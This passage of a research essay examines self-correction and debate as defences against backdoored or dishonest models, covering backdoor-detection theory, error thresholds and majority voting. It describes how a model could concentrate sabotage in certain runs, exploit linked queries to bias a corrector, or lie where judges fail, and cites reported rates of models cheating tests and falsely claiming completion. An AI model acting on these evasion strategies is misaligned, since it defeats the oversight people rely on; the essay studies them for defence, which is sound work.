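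The 1% comes from discarding pairs. The proof guarantees only that the corrector keeps at least an eighth of them. In the worst case, all the bad answers are in the pairs it keeps, so they can be up to eight times as common there as in the full set.

Fitting a new linear function of n variables takes on the order of n clean labels, while the corrector uses none. This advantage is small for 100 variables, because the few hundred labels needed to check the model's accuracy may be enough to fit the function directly. The advantage is large for a million variables, but the model's answers must then be accurate to one part in 20 million of the desired margin.

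Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version that uses some clean labels to reduce the error. It assumes that the noise in the true labels is symmetric and not under the attacker's control. An attacker can bias the basic method by making the model's errors depend on the distance from x. This version estimates the bias by comparing the model's answers with clean labels, and subtracts it. It then divides the results into batches, takes the median of each and averages the medians. It uses medians within batches because a single extreme value can ruin a batch's average.

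This version tolerates up to 10% bad answers. With about √n · ln n clean labels, an error of δ/n grows to at most δ/n^(1/10) for large n. The corrected value is right on average at every input, so the attacker can make it noisier but can't consistently push it in one direction.

### Polynomial labels

For polynomials of degree d, Goldwasser and colleagues adapt the random-line corrector to real numbers. To estimate the polynomial's value at x, the corrector picks a random ray from x and interpolates from d + 1 points on it, each uniformly distributed over the region. It repeats this for many rays and returns the median estimate.

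The method tolerates a share of bad answers up to 1/(20d). This limit scales as 1/d, as it does for plain interpolation over a finite field. The factor of 20 leaves room for noise in the true labels and for rounds in which two points are too close together. Each round then gives a good value with probability at least 19/30, which is enough for the median to work.

The other answers must be within δ/(4(80nd²)^d) of the true labels for the corrected value to be within δ of the polynomial. The table shows how fast the factor 4(80nd²)^d grows.

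| Method | Bad answers tolerated | Error growth | Growth for n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic linear method | 1% | 20n | 2,000 |
| Polynomial method, d = 1 | 5% | 320n | 32,000 |
| Polynomial method, d = 2 | 2.5% | 4(320n)² | 4.1 billion |
| Polynomial method, d = 3 | 1.7% | 4(720n)³ | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Polynomial method, d = 10 | 0.5% | 4(8,000n)¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁵⁹ |

The last row covers the permanent of a 10 × 10 matrix of real numbers, which has degree 10 in 100 variables. Over a large finite field, the curve corrector can correct a solver for it that is wrong on 45% of inputs. Over the real numbers, the guarantee requires answers accurate to about 60 digits. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic has about 16, so even degree 3 is borderline practical.

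These figures are upper bounds on the error, and the true growth may be much smaller. But Goldwasser and colleagues show that some growth of the form n^(Ω(d)), meaning n raised to at least a constant multiple of d, is unavoidable for any corrector that must come close to the true polynomial. For even d, they compare the polynomial that is zero everywhere with

(1 − |x|²)^(d/2)

on the unit ball, where |x| is the distance from the center. The two differ by 1 at the center but are nearly equal close to the surface, where most of the volume is.

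For n = 100 and d = 4, the two polynomials differ by at most 0.01 on all but 0.5% of the ball. A model that always returns 0 is therefore accurate enough for either polynomial, but the correct value at the center is 0 for one and 1 for the other. Any corrector must be off by at least 0.5 for one of them, which is 50 times the model's typical error. The upper bound for the same n and d is about 10²¹, far above this lower bound of 50.

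The example shows, over the real numbers, the same ambiguity that arises when errors exceed half the distance. Two different real polynomials are equal at almost no inputs, so with exact answers their distance is 1 and the unique-decoding limit is one half. But with approximate answers, two polynomials can be too close to tell apart on almost every input and still be far apart at x.

### Re-estimating the Fourier coefficients

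Goldwasser and colleagues also give a *global* method, which produces a complete clean model instead of correcting one input at a time. It uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm on bit strings. With bits and labels written as +1 and −1, every function is a weighted sum of parities. The weights, called *Fourier coefficients*, are the correlations between each parity and the function. The method assumes that the true labels are close to a function whose nonzero coefficients all have absolute value at least τ.

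For example, the majority of three bits is

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2,

so it has four nonzero coefficients, all of absolute value 1/2. An accurate model has similar coefficients, whatever its remaining errors are. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm queries the model and finds the parities with large coefficients, in this case the same four. The method then discards the model's coefficients and estimates new ones from clean labels.

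The attacker could influence the result only by changing which parities are on the list. The proof rules this out by requiring the model's mean squared error to be at most (τ/6)². Each of the model's coefficients is then within τ/3 of the true one, so those that should be zero remain clearly smaller than the others. The new model therefore has almost the same distribution whichever accurate model the attacker supplied.

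For yes-or-no labels, the theorem allows an error rate of (τ/12)², which is 0.17% for the majority of three bits. This is stricter than necessary. Flipping a fraction η of the ±1 values moves each coefficient by at most 2η, so the list would stay the same up to an error rate of τ/12, or about 4% for the same function.

The global method is most useful for functions such as decision trees of depth log₂ n, where τ is at least 2/n. The fastest known general algorithm for learning these from random samples takes about n^(log n) time, while the global method takes polynomial time because it uses the model's answers to find which parities matter. But with 1,024 variables, the theorem allows only about one error in 38 million inputs, and even the weaker condition allows only about one in 6,000.

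### Randomized smoothing

A better-known defense, *randomized smoothing*, also queries the model at several points and combines the answers. It uses points close to x, assuming that the model is right on most of them. This works against small changes to the input of an honestly trained model. But an attacker who controls the model can make it wrong throughout the neighborhood of x. In 100 dimensions, a ball of radius 1/2 fills only 2^(−100) of the unit ball's volume, so errors confined to such a ball have no measurable effect on average accuracy.

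The self-corrector avoids this by querying points spread over the whole region. But it needs a rule that relates the label at x to labels far away, while smoothing only needs labels that rarely change between nearby points.

### Detecting a trigger at run time

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who examines the model's full description and decides whether a particular input is a trigger. In their game, an attacker picks a yes-or-no function f from a known class and a distribution of inputs. The trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker picks a second function from the class that differs from f at the trigger but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either f with a random input or the second function with the trigger, and must tell which.

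The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing the trigger, "altering" a function could mean removing an existing backdoor, and the defender couldn't tell the altered function from the original.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/V. Here V is the *VC dimension* of the class, the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every pattern of yes and no. The defender predicts the function's value at the given input from its values on random inputs, repeats this with new samples, and raises the alarm if most predictions disagree with the actual value. A reliable prediction takes several times V samples, none of which should be inputs that the attacker changed. Plain interpolation has a limit on the order of 1/d for the same reason.

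If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions, that class also has an efficient defense. But under cryptographic assumptions, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defense works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. An efficient general-purpose detector is therefore impossible in their setting, even with full access to the model, and an efficient defense has to use some restriction on the functions. Defense can also be easier than learning. For example, defending small decision trees with uniformly random inputs takes no longer than evaluating a single tree.

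The two papers make nearly opposite assumptions about the attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker choose the input but not the true labels, whereas Christiano and colleagues let the attacker choose the original function but not the trigger. The defender in Christiano and colleagues' setting must identify any deviation from that function exactly, while a corrector only has to return a value the attacker didn't influence.

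*Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, cites both lines of work and lists when defense is possible as an open problem. It also poses the problem of finding a natural class of functions that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

### Searching for self-reductions

Self-correction would be more widely applicable if more functions had random self-reductions. For about forty years, experts derived these by hand. Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Randomized Reductions*, automate the search with a program called Bitween, which looks for an equation connecting f(x) with the values of f at related random inputs:

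1. Draw random values of x and r, and evaluate f at x, r, x + r, x − r and x·r.
2. Form all products of these values up to a chosen degree, usually two or three.
3. Use linear regression to find a weighted sum of the products that equals zero, repeatedly dropping terms with very small weights.
4. Round the weights to simple fractions, and check the resulting equation with computer algebra.

From 15 random samples, Bitween found the first known reduction for the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is common in neural networks. With a = σ(r) and b = σ(x + r), it is

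σ(x) = b(1 − a)/(a + b − 2ab).

The formula works because σ(x)/(1 − σ(x)) equals eˣ, so dividing this ratio at x + r by the ratio at r gives the ratio at x. If a = 0.8 and b = 0.9, for example, the ratios are 4 and 9, their quotient is 9/4 = 2.25, and σ(x) is 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69.

The benchmark consists of 80 mathematical functions, including logarithms, trigonometric functions, and activation and loss functions from machine learning. Bitween found reductions for 54% of these functions with its fixed set of queries. In a second version, a language model proposes other queries and uses Bitween to test them. This version found reductions for 80% of the functions with Claude Opus 4.1, compared with 64% for the same model without Bitween's tools. One of the new reductions, for f(x) = e^(x²), is f(x)f(y) = f(√(x² + y²)). The second version also found reductions for all 17 additional functions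 of matrices, quaternions and similar objects, compared with 11 for the fixed queries.

Erata and colleagues note that failing to find a reduction doesn't show that none exists. An 80% success rate on this benchmark also doesn't mean that most functions have one, because the benchmark contains standard functions with short formulas, many of which satisfy well-known identities.

A correct identity may also be a poor self-corrector. If r is uniform between −10 and 10, the distribution of x + r still depends on x, so an attacker can target it, as with the two-call corrector on a convex region. Small errors can also grow. For x = −1 and r = 10, the formula should give about 0.27, but raising the answer for σ(10) by 0.00001 lowers the result to about 0.22.

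### What this means for real neural networks

Goldwasser and colleagues prove theorems and report no experiments. They describe their results as preliminary evidence and ask whether broader families of functions that are common in real data have suitable self-reductions. Erata and colleagues test functions that appear inside neural networks, but not the functions that trained networks compute. Correcting the sigmoid at every neuron wouldn't remove a backdoor stored in the weights, because the network could compute each sigmoid correctly and still give the attacker's output.

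A corrector for a language model would have to compute the right answer to a prompt from the model's answers to other prompts, each of which looks ordinary. Neither paper provides such a reduction for text. The tax example has the same problem, since nothing suggests that fraud is a low-degree polynomial in the entries of a tax return, or that real returns are uniformly distributed over a convex region.

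Researchers have tested other backdoor defenses on language models, but these need information about the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) presents a method that edits a model's weights to remove a backdoor once the defender knows the trigger and how the attacker inserts it.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows when a defender can learn the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If the attacker installed the rule only through the labels of training examples, the training procedure is an algorithm for learning it. A defender who knows the procedure and has as many labeled examples as the attacker used can therefore learn the rule by running the procedure again. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstructing the rule rose together when the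 rule depended on a single secret position in the input. When it depended on a random key that made it hard to learn, both stayed at chance level.

The result doesn't cover backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights or hides in the randomness of training, as in the 2022 construction. It also assumes that the defender can get labeled examples of triggers. A self-corrector has neither limitation, but it works only if the true labels have a suitable structure.

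## What does the threshold mean for an AI that sometimes answers dishonestly?

A model can become dishonest without anyone planting errors in it. Training rewards answers that look right to a judge, so a model may learn to give false ones where the judge won't notice. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) hopes to prevent this with asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process with enough data, time and network capacity gives a model a specified property. In its 2025 research agenda, the team expects such proofs to guarantee honesty on only a 1 − ε share of questions, for some small ε. A sufficiently advanced model might choose which questions it fails on, though learning theory usually treats the failures as randomly placed.

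### When an average guarantee is enough

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could use such a guarantee. The example is an AI that does research in a sealed data center. The developer trains it through *debate*, in which two AI systems argue over an answer, a human or simulated human judges, and the winner gets a reward. If honesty is the winning strategy, a model that plays almost perfectly should be wrong on only a small share of questions. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, and they assume that every remaining error does as much harm as it can.

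Let ρ be the most damage a single decision can do, k the number of decisions between training updates, and T the total number of decisions. The total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system, is then at most on the order of

ρk√T + ρε′T,

where ε′ is the error rate after training. The first term is the cost of retraining with a delay. The second counts every remaining error at full damage. With ε′ = 0.1%, 100,000 decisions can include about 100 such errors. That may be acceptable if each does little harm, but not if a single one can cause a disaster.

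How errors are distributed also matters when it takes several to cause harm. Suppose sabotaging a project takes ten bad actions in the same run of the data center, and the model averages two per run. If the bad actions occur independently, about one run in 20,000 will contain ten or more. If the model can concentrate them in certain runs, it could sabotage up to one run in five, the maximum under Markov's inequality. Buhl and colleagues reset the data center after each run to isolate the runs, but they note that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

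UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs, so that no single response determines the result. If the outputs are numbers between 0 and 1, a 1% share of dishonest answers can shift the average by only about 0.01, no matter which questions the model answers dishonestly. This doesn't help a user who needs the answer to one particular question.

### What self-correction would add

A self-corrector's guarantee holds for each question, even if the model chooses which questions to answer wrongly. Suppose a model computes permanents of 10 × 10 matrices modulo a large prime and chooses to get 1% of them wrong, including the one the user cares about. On a random line through that matrix, the eleven answers the corrector needs are all right with probability at least 89%. A majority vote over 46 lines, which takes 506 queries, is therefore wrong with probability below one in a million.

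The user also doesn't have to find the failures. UK AISI lists estimating very small probabilities as an open problem, because a system may evade supervision by misbehaving only in rare cases where supervision predictably fails. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million with 95% confidence, a tester needs about three million random samples without a failure. The corrector only requires an error rate below 1%, which a tester can establish with the same confidence from about 300 random samples without a failure.

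The guarantee has three requirements:

1. The right answer must be computable from the answers to other questions, each of which looks random on its own.
2. The model's error rate on those random questions must be below the corrector's limit.
3. The model's answer to each question must not depend on the other questions in the same run.

Polynomials meet the first requirement through interpolation. Nobody has found a comparable reduction for a question such as whether a research plan has a hidden flaw. Rewording the question isn't enough, because each version still reveals to the model what the user wants to know.

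The user can check the second requirement by testing the model on uniformly random inputs, because each of the corrector's queries has the same distribution. A model that sees one query at a time can't behave well in the test and badly in use unless something else, such as the date or the wording of the request, distinguishes the two.

The third requirement is easy to violate by accident. Suppose the user sends both queries of the two-call corrector for linear functions, x + r and r, in the same conversation. The model can subtract them to find x. If x is an input it answers dishonestly, it adds 1 to its first answer. Otherwise, it answers both queries correctly. Its error rate on single random questions is zero, yet the corrector always returns f(x) + 1 for that input.

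The user therefore has to send each query to a fresh copy of the model with no memory of the others. It doesn't matter if the copies are identical or try to coordinate, because a single query contains no information about x. They can only agree beforehand on which inputs to get wrong, and the theorem covers the worst such agreement.

The guarantee is a theorem when all three requirements hold. An AI's answers to ordinary questions don't meet the first requirement, so the guarantee applies to them only by analogy.

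### Irving's protocol for mistaken judges

The same problem arises with human judges, who may be systematically wrong about some questions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a debate protocol that allows for such errors. *Scalable oversight* means supervising AI systems on tasks that humans can't easily judge. In Irving's model, the human takes the place of the solver.

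The theory behind debate starts from a computation that is too long to run in full. The computation divides a question into a tree of smaller ones and asks humans to answer those at the ends of the branches. A debate follows only part of this tree. If humans always get a certain question wrong, asking them again doesn't help, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate toward that question.

Irving assumes that humans are wrong on at most an ε-fraction of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. This is an error rate in the usual sense, with μ in place of the uniform distribution. In the debate, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob gets an extra power:

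- He chooses a set of questions whose total probability under μ is at most ε.
- Whenever the debate uses a human's answer to one of these questions, he can replace it with any answer he likes.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that holds up whatever Bob does. Suppose she defends a false statement that would pass only because of human errors. If Irving's assumption is true, Bob can choose exactly the questions that humans get wrong and correct their answers, so Alice loses. But Bob can also defeat a true statement if it depends on too few answers.

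For example, let μ be uniform over 1,000 questions and let ε = 1%, so Bob can rewrite ten answers. He can defeat any argument that depends on a single answer. If Alice's argument depends on the majority of 21 answers and humans answer all of them in her favor, Bob's ten rewrites can't change the outcome. But humans may have got ten of those 21 wrong, in which case Bob needs to change only one more. To be sure of winning, Alice needs 41 answers whose true values support her, so that 21 remain after ten human errors and ten rewrites.

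A true statement must therefore hold even if a 2ε share of the answers changes. Unique decoding has the same factor of two, which is why its limit is half the distance. This comparison follows from the rules of the protocol, though Irving doesn't draw it. In a comment on UK AISI's agenda, he describes a version that reports uncertainty when errors in some ε share of the answers could reverse the result, much as a decoder reports failure when no polynomial fits well enough.

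The result is less clear for debaters with limited computing power, who can consider only sets of errors that have an efficient description. Irving expects, though "not with confidence", that something useful can still be proved. Bob's set is also far too large to write down.

Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start and ask Cliff about each question as it comes up. Cliff restarts from the saved state every time, so its decision about one question can't depend on the others. The judge checks that Cliff doesn't reject too many questions by drawing random ones from μ, and doesn't need to know the right answers to do this. The difficulty is that Cliff must have planned for much of the debate before it begins.

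### Natural and induced questions

The protocol depends on the question distribution μ, which could be the *natural* distribution (the questions people normally face) or the *induced* distribution (the questions that trained debaters lead to). The two may be very different. If humans are wrong on only 0.1% of natural questions but every debate ends on a question they get wrong, the relevant error rate is 100%.

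We can determine the induced distribution by observing how the trained debaters behave, while the natural one may be unknown. Irving points out that the bound on human error is still an assumption in both cases.

If the debaters make no question more than c times as likely as it is under μ, humans are wrong on at most a cε share of the questions that come up. With ε = 0.1% and c = 100, this share can be as high as 10%, and with c = 1,000 the bound guarantees nothing. A random self-reduction to uniform queries keeps c at 1 because the corrector picks its questions using its own coin flips, but debaters choose questions to help them win, so c can be larger.

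### Wei Dai's objections

In the comments on Irving's post, Wei Dai raised two objections. The first is that experiments can't determine ε, because for many of the questions there are no right answers to compare with the human ones.

Irving replied that more resources sometimes give more accurate answers, for example when a team of experts spends longer on a question. If μ is known, those answers give some idea of ε. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this second option "isn't amazing". It doesn't establish the assumption, because humans may be wrong more often than the largest ε that still allows progress. The first option finds only the errors that experts don't share.

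In the second objection, Wei Dai replaces the human with an oracle that says whether any given program ever stops running. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers bear on a particular program, T. Bob can rewrite all of these, so Alice can't win unless she can determine without the oracle whether T stops. Irving's reply doesn't address this.

The second objection seems more serious, because it would remain even if we knew ε exactly. Self-correction avoids this objection only because the evidence about a polynomial's value at x is spread over the whole input space, so an adversary can't destroy that evidence with a few errors.

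Having many equivalent versions of a question doesn't protect against deliberately placed errors. A graph with 20 vertices has at most 20! renamed copies, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, while there are about 1.6 × 10⁵⁷ graphs on 20 labeled vertices. If Bob can rewrite even one in a trillion of the answers for all these graphs, he can rewrite the answer for every copy. Nareddy and Mishra's method of renaming vertices therefore needs errors to be placed randomly.

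Many practical questions fall between these extremes because several sources of evidence may bear on them, but it is hard to tell whether those sources are independent. UK AISI lists this as an open problem and notes that human biases are highly correlated across judges and over time.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, called for a more detailed model of human error. Tired judges make mostly random mistakes, while manipulated ones make predictable mistakes in a particular direction. The distinction also matters in decoding, where a decoder can sometimes correct twice as many random errors as adversarial ones.

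### Asking one question many times

Since most subjects have no random self-reduction, developers often ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer. This resembles the self-corrector's majority vote, but it can make a model with a low overall error rate less accurate.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and it is right 90% of the time on 60% of them and 40% of the time on the rest. Its overall error rate is 30%. Taking the majority vote of 101 samples per question makes it almost always right on the first group but right only about 2% of the time on the second, so the overall error rate rises to about 39%. For a low-degree polynomial over a large field, the curve corrector would turn a solver with the same 30% error rate into one that is right on every input.

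The corrector spreads its queries over the whole input space, so its success depends on the average error rate. Resampling repeats one question, so it depends on the error rate at that question, and if the model is usually wrong there, more samples only make the wrong answer more certain. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves the related result that, with enough samples, majority voting can fall short of the best answer by a constant amount, even when an accurate reward model weights the votes.

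Self-correction differs most from resampling when a model lies consistently. If a model answers 1% of questions falsely, and repeats the same false answer each time it is asked one of them, a self-corrector would correct all of those answers, while resampling would return the false answer every time. If the false answers cover more than half of the inputs and all fit a single wrong polynomial, self-correction also returns false answers on nearly every input.

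Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured how often the right answer is available but loses the vote. They gave 150 competition mathematics problems to three open reasoning models and sampled 16 responses to each. The majority was right in 78.4% of cases, and the right answer appeared among the responses in 87.7%. When the majority was wrong, the right answer was present 43% of the time. In the other 57%, no method of choosing among the responses could have found it. The list-decoding theorem, by contrast, guarantees that the right candidate is on the list.

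A correct answer that loses a vote is not always close to winning. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) studied cases where a model planning a workflow sampled a correct plan but a wrong one won the vote. With one sampling method, GPT-4o-mini produced 18 such cases, and the best correct plan was within two votes of the winner in only one of them.

The same wrong plans also tend to win again. When the researchers repeated the sampling with Qwen3.5-9B, the same wrong plan won in 24 of 25 cases. A different way of generating plans led to the same wrong winner in 14 of 15 shared cases. With GPT-4o-mini, the two methods produced plans that differed more, and only 5 of the 22 wrong winners under one method also won under the other. Varying the procedure can therefore change which error wins, but it doesn't guarantee that errors average out.

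Polling different models has a similar problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the models was right. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of polling on five benchmarks with no convenient way to check an answer. Polling did not consistently improve accuracy, even with 25 times the compute of a single sample. A later version, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, reports that models often agree because they make the same mistakes.

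These results are also relevant to Buhl and colleagues' proposal to check each finished research paper with several debates and use it only if it passes all of them. If each debate had an independent 5% chance of passing a false paper, all five of five debates would pass it about three times in ten million. But if debate always passes certain false papers, five debates are no better than one for those papers.

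### Who supplies the trusted answers

When the vote can't identify the right answer, someone has to supply information from outside, such as a trusted answer that picks a program from a list. For polynomials, the source can be imperfect. Suppose two candidates of degree 10 modulo 10,007 remain, one correct and one wrong, and a human reviewer is wrong on 5% of inputs. The user asks the reviewer about eleven random inputs and keeps the candidate that matches more of the answers. The wrong candidate can match only where the reviewer is wrong or the candidates agree, which is at most 5.1% of inputs. The probability that it matches six or more of the eleven answers is below one in 100,000.

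This works because two different polynomials disagree almost everywhere, but an honest model and a dishonest one may disagree on only 2% of ordinary questions. If reviewers are wrong on the same 2%, they will always favor the dishonest model, however many questions the user asks.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that training pushes models in this direction even if they don't intend to deceive. Human approval rewards research that looks correct, so the remaining errors are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Models with the same weights and training data may also make the same errors, so ten papers that support the same conclusion can provide much less evidence than ten independent ones.

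Better reviewing can only partly reduce the problem. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in oversight. Buhl and colleagues suggest comparing human judgments with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but note that the results may not apply to fields where nobody can check the answers.

Other models are not an independent source either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors by AI judges from different companies are about as correlated as errors by judges from the same company. In up to 28% of comparisons, the difference between two systems was statistically significant when the test treated every judge's vote as independent, but not when it allowed for the correlation.

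Programs did better in Ma and Zhang's experiments. Ma and Zhang replaced the majority answer only if enough of eight additional attempts agreed on a different one. When six had to agree, programs written and run by the model's own pipeline corrected 2.59 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. Extra reasoning by the same model rarely changed the vote, and never when seven had to agree. More accurate models corrected up to nine errors per 100 cases, but combining them with the original model showed no advantage over using the more accurate model alone. A program can still solve the wrong problem, so its output is useful evidence but not a trusted answer.

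Debate itself can't yet supply trusted answers. Irving, now a co-founder of the alignment organization Resolution, said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that no current method of scalable oversight definitely works at scale. One unsolved problem is *obfuscated arguments*, in which a debater can win with a false argument so complicated that neither side can find the flaw.

### Measured rates of dishonest answers

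Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' measurements of how often their models behave dishonestly on impossible coding tasks. In these measurements, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely says it has finished in 29% of samples.

Neither figure can be compared with the unique-decoding limit, even though the first is close to one half, because the limit applies to the share of all inputs on which the solver is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues note that such behavior seems to get worse on harder tasks, so rates on impossible tasks are weak evidence about ordinary coding. The tasks are also not random inputs to a function that a corrector could recover.

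A rate of wrong guesses would not be η either. Suppose that, of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, a model guesses wrongly on 60% and admits ignorance on the rest. It is then wrong on 12% of all questions if it answers 80% correctly, but on 36% if it answers only 40% correctly.

A wrong answer can be honest, since a model that guesses may believe its answer. UK AISI notes that honesty is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. A self-corrector handles honest mistakes and lies the same way, so η includes both.

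The guessing rate would matter for decoding, though, because admitting ignorance does less damage than a wrong answer. The decoder can simply drop the points where the solver declines to answer. With s such points and e wrong answers out of m, the condition for Berlekamp–Welch decoding becomes

2e + s < m − d.

Suppose the solver doesn't know 600 of 1,000 values of a polynomial of degree 100. If it guesses wrongly on 60% of these and refuses the rest, it gives 360 wrong answers and 240 refusals. Counting each wrong answer twice and each refusal once gives 960, which is more than the 900 allowed. If it guesses wrongly on only 5%, there are 30 wrong answers and 570 refusals. The total is then 630, so the decoder recovers the polynomial.

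η itself is easy to measure for a function with a known self-reduction. For the permanent of 10 × 10 matrices modulo a prime, a tester could draw 1,000 uniformly random matrices, compute the true values with Ryser's formula and count the model's errors. This would give η to within about three percentage points. Neither of the coding tests measures a model on a function of this kind.
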